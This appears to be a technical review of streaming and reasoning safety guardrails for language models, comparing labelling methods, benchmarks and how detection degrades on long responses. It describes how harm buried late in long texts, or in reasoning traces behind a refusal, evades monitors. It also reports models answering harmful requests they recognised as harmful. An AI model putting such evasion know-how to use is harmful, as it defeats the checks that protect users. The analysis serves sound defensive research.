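According to Lenin and colleagues, the Qwen team located the first unsafe token in an unsafe response by sampling continuations from every point in it and having the whole-response version of Qwen3Guard judge them. The team then chose the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, and a language model confirmed the choice. The team trained Qwen3Guard-Stream on these labels to classify each token. It flags a response only after two tokens in a row that it classifies as unsafe.

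This labels a point as unsafe when the response is likely to turn out badly, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet. FreoStream, from June 2026, also anticipates text that the model has not yet written. Anticipation could help with a response that drifts gradually towards instructions. It seems less useful for the packing guide, where nothing in the advice about rolling up shirts suggests that a paragraph on banned items will follow.

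Even on ordinary responses, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard is somewhat less accurate than the whole-response version. At 4 billion parameters, the streaming version averages an F1 of 81.0% on six public test sets, and the whole-response version averages 83.6%.

On SafetyNIAH, the streaming version loses 66 points, more than the 54 lost by the 8-billion-parameter whole-response version. This is somewhat surprising, because a streaming guardrail can flag a harmful passage as soon as it appears, before later filler dilutes it. But earlier filler can still dilute the passage. In a 32,768-word text, a passage at the halfway point comes after more than 16,000 words.

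The labels may be part of the problem, because they depend on verdicts from the whole-response version, which also does badly on long texts. If the Qwen team used the same procedure to label very long responses, the labels would miss much of the harm that the model was supposed to learn to detect. Sampling a continuation from each of the 6,700 tokens in a 5,000-word response would also take a lot of compute.

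### Sentence-level labels

SentGuard checks a response after each sentence, when there is usually a complete thought to judge. To train it, Yu and colleagues marked the first sentence in each unsafe response that showed clear harm, then cut the response off at several points. Up to two versions that end before that sentence are labelled "safe". The full response and up to three versions that end just after the harm appears are labelled "unsafe". The StreamSafe dataset has about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 partial ones.

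SentGuard's training loss is the usual loss on full responses plus four times the loss on partial ones. This trains SentGuard to change its verdict at the right sentence and to keep its verdict correct once the response is complete.

Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard catches 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, on average across five test sets, with a false positive rate of 7.4%. The program that splits the text also cuts at commas, so each "sentence" averages only about 10 tokens, and two of them cover roughly the first 20 tokens of the response.

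They also give the share of each unsafe response that SentGuard reads before flagging it and the average number of tokens this saves. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how long the responses are and where SentGuard stops reading.

| Test set | Share read before the flag | Tokens saved | Length of response (calculated) | Tokens read (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 87 | 23 |
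| SafeRLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 111 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 180 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 273 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 473 | 22 |

SentGuard stops after about 20 tokens on every test set. The share of each response it reads falls from 27% to 5% only because the responses get longer. Such percentages, including the Streaming Content Monitor's 18%, are hard to interpret without knowing how long the responses are and where the harm occurs.

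Such early flags may rely partly on combining the prompt with the opening words of the response, a shortcut that Lenin and colleagues found in HaloGuard 2.0. SentGuard receives the prompt, although its instructions are to judge only the response. On WildGuardTest, it flags 83% of unsafe responses after the first piece, or about 10 tokens, and it flags only 4.5% of safe responses at any point.

Training on partial examples makes SentGuard react sooner. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught 61% of unsafe responses within two pieces when trained on full responses alone, and 89% when partial ones were added. Yu and colleagues argue that this improvement doesn't come only from a greater tendency to flag everything, because the gains persist later in the response. However, a lower threshold could also produce gains that persist, and the comparison doesn't include false positive rates.

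Repeated checks add little delay on short responses. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check and usually finishes before the model has written the next piece. But a 5,000-word response would need about 670 checks. If SentGuard reread the response from the start each time, it would process roughly 2.2 million response tokens in total, although storing earlier computations could avoid most of that work.

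### HaloGuard 2.0: labels from the point where harm begins

HaloGuard 2.0 has the most detailed labels and the most direct test of late harm. Its English version has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on 584,575 responses. Lenin and colleagues label every token before the harm begins as "safe" and every later token as "unsafe", including any harmless text that follows. Each label therefore records whether the response up to that token is unsafe.

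The first 478,532 responses came from several language models. For the unsafe ones, a judge model quoted the first harmful passage, and a program located the quotation in the text. If two judges disagreed on a response, it did not count towards the loss.

The loss gives extra weight to the tokens around the start of the harm:

L = Σ w_t × CE_t / Σ w_t

CE_t is the cross-entropy loss at token t. The weight w_t is 5 for tokens within 16 of the point where a response turns from safe to harmful, and 1 elsewhere. This rewards the guardrail for changing its verdict at the right time. But the extra weight rarely applied, because few unsafe responses in this first dataset had safe text before the harm, and the guardrail learned to rely on the prompt.

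Lenin and colleagues therefore made another 106,043 responses to correct the guardrail's mistakes. Every safe response is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. Of the unsafe responses, 51.2% open with safe text, such as a caveat or an overview. The generating model wrote the safe and harmful parts separately, so the exact point where the harm starts is known. For this stage, the extra weight near the transition from safe to harmful text is 3.

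Two failed attempts show why the twins matter. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe twins, the guardrail's false positive rate halved, but its recall fell by 17 points. It seems to have learned that whole topics were safe. In another version, different models wrote the two twins in each pair. The guardrail then got 88% of matched test pairs right, up from 13.9%, but its average F1 on public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think it had partly learned to recognise the models' writing styles, so they now use the same model for both twins.

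The released guardrail averages the parameters of the original model and a copy trained on the corrective data. Its scores compare with those of two versions of Qwen3Guard as follows.

| Test set (F1) | Before correction | HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.6% | 96.4% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 71.7% | 81.7% | 67.6% | 69.8% |
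| BeaverTails | 72.3% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| XSTest responses | 68.0% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| WildGuardTest | 58.9% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| Mean | 72.8% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

HaloGuard 2.0 matches a guardrail five times its size, which is impressive, especially since it has to classify a response before the response is complete. But this result depends on two of the six test sets. On the other four, HaloGuard 2.0 averages 81.0%, compared with 83.5% for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard.

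The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Lenin and colleagues used errors on these six test sets to decide which corrective examples to make and chose the flagging thresholds on the same data. Choosing the thresholds on one half of each test set and scoring the other half lowers the mean only slightly, to 83.3%, but this doesn't correct for using test errors to choose the corrective examples. The team did block exact copies of test items and screen for near-duplicates.

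When the guardrail relied less on the prompt, false alarms across the six sets fell from 1,465 to 912. On WildGuardTest, the set with the longest responses, the false positive rate dropped from 14.1% to 4.9%, but the share of harm it missed rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%.

### Catching harm that begins late

In an earlier round of corrective training, Lenin and colleagues compared the averaged guardrail with the one trained further on corrective data.

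| Guardrail in the earlier round | Recall of harm that begins partway through | Mean F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the two models | 47.6% | 81.0% |
| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3% |

A model trained with the released guardrail's recipe thus missed more than half of the late harm. Training on twins can raise detection considerably, but the model that benefits most scores lower on the standard tests. Those tests probably contain little harm that begins late, so a developer who chooses a guardrail by average F1 would choose the one that catches less of it. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and suggest that some operators may prefer a model closer to the corrective one.

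Their main evaluation doesn't report the released guardrail's score on the matched pairs, which would be the clearest evidence of whether the shortcut is gone. The pairs also come from the same generating process as the corrective data, so even a good score would need to be confirmed on data from another source.

The multilingual version gives another reason to doubt that standard tests measure late detection. Its non-English training data labels every unsafe response as unsafe from the first token. It still reaches an F1 of 83.1% across 17 languages, five points above the best competing guardrail scored on the same labels. A high score on that test evidently doesn't require identifying where harm begins.

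### Would these labels help with a 5,000-word response?

Each method would label the 5,000-word packing guide differently.

| Training method | What it would label "safe" | What it would label "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level label | Nothing | The whole guide |
| Streaming Content Monitor | All the other words | The whole guide, plus nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences |
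| Kelp | The first 10 tokens | The last 10 tokens |
| SentGuard | Up to two openings that stop before the paragraph | Up to three openings that stop just after harm appears, and the full guide |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Every token before the paragraph | Every token from the paragraph to the end |

Kelp's labels would be the least informative, since the last 10 tokens might be a harmless farewell. The Streaming Content Monitor's labels would be the most precise. HaloGuard 2.0's labels would mark exactly where the harm starts, which is what a streaming guardrail most needs.

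None of the four could train on the whole packing guide, which has about 6,700 tokens. The training limit is 2,048 tokens for HaloGuard 2.0 and SentGuard and 4,096 for Kelp and the Streaming Content Monitor. HaloGuard 2.0 also leaves an unsafe response out of the loss if the limit cuts off the harmful part. It would leave out the packing guide, because the harmful paragraph comes more than 1,000 tokens after the limit.

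Raising the length limit alone would not be enough. In a 200-token response that turns harmful in the middle, HaloGuard 2.0's extra weight gives the 33 tokens around the transition about half of the total loss weight. In a 6,700-token response, the same tokens get 2.4%. A guardrail could then reach a low loss while being wrong at the transition, so the extra weight would have to grow with response length. The Streaming Content Monitor would face a similar imbalance, because perhaps 1% of the words would be harmful instead of 33%.

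Existing tests of long inputs, such as SafetyNIAH and AprielGuard's, don't isolate the effect of training. A high score could come from the base model, the amount of training data or the length of the examples.

A fair comparison would train the same base model in four ways, combining short or long examples with response-level or token-level labels. The harmful passages would be the same each time, and the long examples would put them at every position. Testing on SafetyNIAH could measure the effect of length, and testing on long responses written as a whole could show whether the guardrail had only learned to detect an abrupt change of subject. Matched safe versions of the training examples would be just as important, because without them a guardrail could learn to associate length with harm.

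Until someone runs that comparison, an operator can keep a streaming guardrail's input close to its training length by giving it only the most recent 2,000 tokens or so. The bad paragraph in the packing guide would then make up a much larger share of the input, wherever it appeared. But the input would no longer include a disclaimer or definition from several pages earlier, and the risk of a false alarm would still grow with the length of the response, as it does in chunked detection.

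## Do guardrails that reason before their verdict do better on long responses?

Some guardrail models write an explanation as well as a verdict. In the fairest comparisons on short benchmarks, training a guardrail to write explanations raises F1 by about one to three points over training on labels alone. But in SafetyNIAH, which hides short harmful texts in harmless filler, three guardrails that reason before their verdict lost 15, 44 and 63 points of unsafe recall as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words.

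### ThinkGuard: the verdict comes first

ThinkGuard writes its explanation after the verdict, although it is often grouped with reasoning guardrails. Wen and colleagues took labelled prompts and responses from BeaverTails and had two larger models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, write a critique justifying each label. They then trained Llama Guard 3 on two-round conversations, with the verdict in the first round and the critique in the second.

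The training loss adds the two parts together:

L = −ln p(y | q, r) − Σ_t ln p(c_t | c_1 … c_(t−1), q, r, y)

Here y is the label, c_t is token t of the critique, and q and r are the prompt and response. The critique depends on the verdict but not vice versa, so an operator can stop ThinkGuard after the first round and get the same verdict with the usual amount of compute. Any gain in accuracy must come from training, where learning to write critiques changes the same parameters that produce the verdict.

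| Test set (F1) | Llama Guard 3 | Further trained on labels only | ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.5% | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| ToxicChat | 43.4% | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.2% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 72.6% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Reported average | 64.4% | 72.3% | 74.8% |

ThinkGuard scores 10.4 points higher on average than Llama Guard 3, but extra training on labels alone accounts for 7.9 of those points. Adding critiques improved scores on two test sets and slightly lowered the score on BeaverTails, the source of the training data. The critiques may keep the guardrail from overfitting to the way that dataset was labelled.

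The SafetyNIAH results don't include ThinkGuard, but its design gives little reason to expect an advantage on long text, because it writes its explanation after its verdict. If the bad paragraph in the packing guide gets too little attention to affect the verdict, ThinkGuard will call the guide safe and then explain why.

### GuardReasoner: the reasoning comes first

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) put the reasoning before the verdict. They gave GPT-4o the prompt, response and correct label for each of 127,544 examples from four existing datasets. GPT-4o then wrote the steps that lead to the label, on average between three and four per example.

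If R is the reasoning, Y the labels and I the instruction, the loss for one example is

L = −ln p(R | I, q, r) − ln p(Y | R, I, q, r)

The second term now includes R, so the reasoning can change the verdict. The reasoning also gives the guardrail much more to learn from. The finished 8-billion-parameter model writes about 260 tokens per text, compared with 17 for a version that outputs only labels. More than 90% of the tokens the full model learns to predict are therefore reasoning. Unlike a response-level label, reasoning can show which passage makes a response unsafe.

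However, GPT-4o was given the label before it wrote the reasoning, so it would have justified a wrong label too. About two-thirds of the examples come from WildGuard's training data, where GPT-4's response-harm labels disagreed with human votes on nearly one in five of the items that WildGuard's developers checked.

A second training stage focuses on hard cases. The model judges each example several times, with some randomness in its output. Liu and colleagues keep the examples it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and pair a correct output with an incorrect one. Direct preference optimization, a method for learning from such pairs, then makes the correct output more probable relative to the incorrect one. Examples the model gets wrong more often receive more weight, between 0.8 and 1.2. Liu and colleagues also use three more models, trained on different parts of the data, to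 get more hard cases.

The table shows average F1 on five tests of response harm after each kind of training.

| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from WildGuard's data only | 72.1% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Labels from all four datasets | 78.0% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Labels and reasoning | 78.5% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Labels and reasoning, then hard cases | 79.8% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

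At 8 billion parameters, adding reasoning raises F1 by 0.3 points, and the hard cases add another 0.9. At 3 billion, the gain over the label-only model is much larger, but that model got worse with more data, which suggests that its training went badly. The paper's headline gain of 20.8 points over Llama Guard 3 is an average over three tasks, including refusal detection, which Llama Guard 3 wasn't built to do.

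Another way to test reasoning is to change only a general model's prompt. On the same response tests, telling the model to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score from 69.4% to 74.5%, but GPT-4's only from 71.8% to 72.4%. GPT-4o declined to judge 37% of items on average across the tests, and Liu and colleagues counted those as "harmful", so part of its gain could come from a change in which items it declined.

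Written reasoning can also help people find wrong labels. Three annotators reviewed only the items where the 8-billion-parameter model's verdict differed from the label, and they could see its explanations, so their corrections were almost certain to favour it. The corrections raised its F1 on prompts from 81.1% to 89.9%, while Llama Guard 3 gained only 0.9 points.

*RSafe* (2025) also has the guardrail reason first, but trains it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying reasoning to imitate.

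### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning about a supplied policy

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard-20B from its open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The operator writes a policy and puts it in the prompt with the text to be judged. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, then gives its verdict in the format the operator requested. Chen and colleagues therefore list its detection task and output format as "custom".

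It shows no clear advantage on short text. In SafetyNIAH's 256-word texts, it caught about as much harm as YuFeng-XGuard but wrongly flagged 18.9% of the safe texts, compared with YuFeng-XGuard's 10.6%. These figures depend on the policy in the prompt, and a policy with narrower definitions might have produced fewer false alarms.

### What happens as the text gets longer

The table compares the three reasoning guardrails with four that were tested on their verdicts alone.

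| Guardrail | Base model | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 | At 32,768 | Total loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | gpt-oss-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 14.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 43.9 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 77.2% | 23.6% | 14.6% | 62.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 51.6 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 39.3 |
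| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 61.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 86.3 |

gpt-oss-safeguard holds up best of all 15 configurations, and unreadable answers may explain much of the recall it does lose. At 32,768 words, 6.5% of its answers were unreadable. If all of these came on harmful texts, they would account for about 11 of the 15 points.

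Without gpt-oss-safeguard, the guardrails that reason have no advantage on average. GuardReasoner and Nemotron Reasoning lose an average of 53 points, about the same as the 12 other configurations.

GuardReasoner still looks better than the most similar guardrails at moderate lengths. It loses 25 points by 4,096 words, while the three label-only guardrails built on Llama 3.1 8B lose 40 to 47. It also keeps far more recall than WildGuard, which shares most of its training data. Reasoning might explain both differences, but the three Llama guardrails have different training data, and WildGuard has a different base model. Nemotron Reasoning loses 54 points by the same length, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

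### Finding the passage or judging it

Reasoning can help only if it mentions the harmful passage. Suppose it does so in a share p of harmful texts. The guardrail's recall is then

recall = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where a is its recall when the reasoning mentions the passage and b is its recall when it doesn't. If a is 95%, b is 5% and p is 50%, recall is 50%. Perfect judgement of every passage it mentions would add only 2.5 points. Mentioning the passage in 80% of texts instead would add 27.

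On long texts, GuardReasoner's recall is 38 points lower when the needle is in the inner positions than when it is at the ends, and Nemotron Reasoning's is 44 points lower. This suggests that they often fail to find the needle, since position should matter much less if they were simply bad at judging it. Researchers could check this directly by counting how often the models' written reasoning mentions the needle.

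GuardReasoner's reasoning is also short, usually 260 tokens. For a 32,768-word text, that is one token of reasoning for every 165 tokens of text, which isn't enough to go through it passage by passage. An operator could split the text into 512-word pieces and have the guardrail reason about each one, but it would then generate about 16,600 tokens.

Using reasoning only on suspicious pieces would take less compute. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar arrangement, in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Harm that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. The light guardrail would therefore also have to check long responses in pieces, or the reasoning guardrail would miss the same harm.

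### Other explanations for the difference

Size could explain the order of the three reasoning guardrails, since the largest loses the least recall and the smallest loses the most. Across the full set of guardrails, however, larger models don't reliably lose less. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, loses 48 points, more than GuardReasoner does with 8 billion.

The base model may matter more. gpt-oss-20b could reason before OpenAI turned it into a guardrail, while GuardReasoner learned to reason from GPT-4o's examples. A base model that handles long documents well may also keep that ability after safety training. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting a wide range of misuse requires general capability. Kramár and colleagues' results are consistent with this: Gemini Flash and Pro kept their detection rates on very long prompts, while the smaller Flash Lite did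 not.

The length of the training examples is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues truncated GuardReasoner's training examples at 2,048 tokens, while the longest SafetyNIAH texts have about 43,000. Chen and colleagues don't list the training lengths for the guardrails they tested, so their table can't separate this effect from the effects of model size, base model or reasoning.

Running GuardReasoner and a label-only version of it on SafetyNIAH would be a fair test, and would show much more clearly what the reasoning contributes. This would take little compute. Liu and colleagues trained such a label-only version with the same base model and datasets, which took about 21 hours of GPU time at 8 billion parameters.

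### Harm in the trace but not in the answer

A guardrail that checks only the final answer can miss harm in the reasoning trace, as in the earlier example about hiding mace from airport security.

ReasoningShield, a 2025 project on detecting harm in reasoning traces, supplied one of the two sets of longer responses that Chen and colleagues extended with Wikipedia text. About 56% of its 2,200 responses are safe, 29% are unsafe and 15% are ambiguous. The extended set leaves out the ambiguous responses, so scores on it don't cover the hardest cases to label.

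*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares reasoning traces with answers. The researchers gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two language models scored every trace and answer on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation). The researchers averaged the two scores for each principle and counted a trace or answer as unsafe if any average was at least 4.

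| Reasoning trace | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Safe | Leak |
| Safe | Unsafe | Escape |

In one leak, a user asked how to cook poison into food to kill someone. GLM-Z1-9B's trace covered dosage, ways to mask the taste and how to avoid detection. The model then refused in its answer and suggested a crisis hotline. If the product displays or stores the trace, the refusal doesn't remove the harmful content.

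Average severity was higher in the trace than in the answer for all 15 models, but the largest difference was only 0.028 points, for Gemini-Pro-3.1. But averaging over 20 principles can hide rare severe cases. A single principle rising from 1 to 5 adds 0.2 to a text's average, so a gap of 0.028 could mean one such rise in every seven prompts or many slight differences. Severe failures were most common in three small open models, two of them distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

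Three people checked 80 samples on all 20 principles, and the judges agreed with them at least as well as the people agreed with each other. If most of those samples were as mild as the full dataset, few were severe, and the agreement would be weak evidence that the judges rate severe cases correctly. The judges may also have scored some traces lower for restating a harmful request before rejecting it, which would again confuse mention with use. For closed models, the visible trace may be only a summary of the model's reasoning.

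An operator who needs to check both the reasoning trace and the answer should probably run the guardrail on each separately. If they are checked together, a harmful answer after 4,000 words of harmless reasoning would sit at the end of a long text, where guardrails detect harm little better than in the middle. If the guardrail reads an unsafe trace together with a refusal, the refusal could make the whole response look safe.

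### Asking the model that wrote the response

Anthropic's self-assessment system, which the company described in October 2026, uses Claude itself rather than a separate guardrail. After Claude writes a response, a hidden instruction prompts it to judge the whole conversation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessment can include the reason for a flag, the category of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Users don't see the assessment. The system has run since June and covers much of Claude's traffic.

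The check saves computation mainly because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so it can answer one more question without starting again. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news report, says each check uses 10 extra tokens and adds less than 2% more computation, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. A separate guardrail would have to read all 6,700 tokens of a 5,000-word response.

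Ten tokens leave almost no room for written reasoning. If self-assessment works well, it is probably because Claude is far more capable than a typical guardrail. Stored results don't prevent dilution, because the tokens that produce the assessment still divide their attention over the whole conversation.

A model can often recognise harm in a request that it still answers. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking the model for a judgement afterwards could catch some of these cases. But a prompt that manipulated the response is still in the conversation when the model judges that response, and Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harm when users try to evade its safeguards.

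On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure agreement with the other classifier rather than accuracy. If that classifier caught 80% of all harmful conversations and made no false alarms, the true recall of self-assessment could be from 62% to 82%, depending on how many harmful conversations self-assessment caught that the classifier missed. In a separate test, Anthropic removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Prothom Alo reports that Claude still detected 90% of those threats.

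When harm is rare, most flags can be false alarms even with a 1% false positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. False flags are easier to tolerate in a system that only selects conversations for later review. Business Today notes that self-assessment doesn't block anything and that Anthropic still relies on its other safeguards to stop harmful responses in real time.

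Neither news report gives results by conversation length, so the 78% figure could combine high agreement on short conversations with much lower agreement on long ones. If the more compute-intensive classifier also misses harm buried in long conversations, comparing self-assessment with that classifier would not reveal the missed harm. Anthropic could measure how many violations self-assessment catches by placing known violations at different points in conversations of different lengths.
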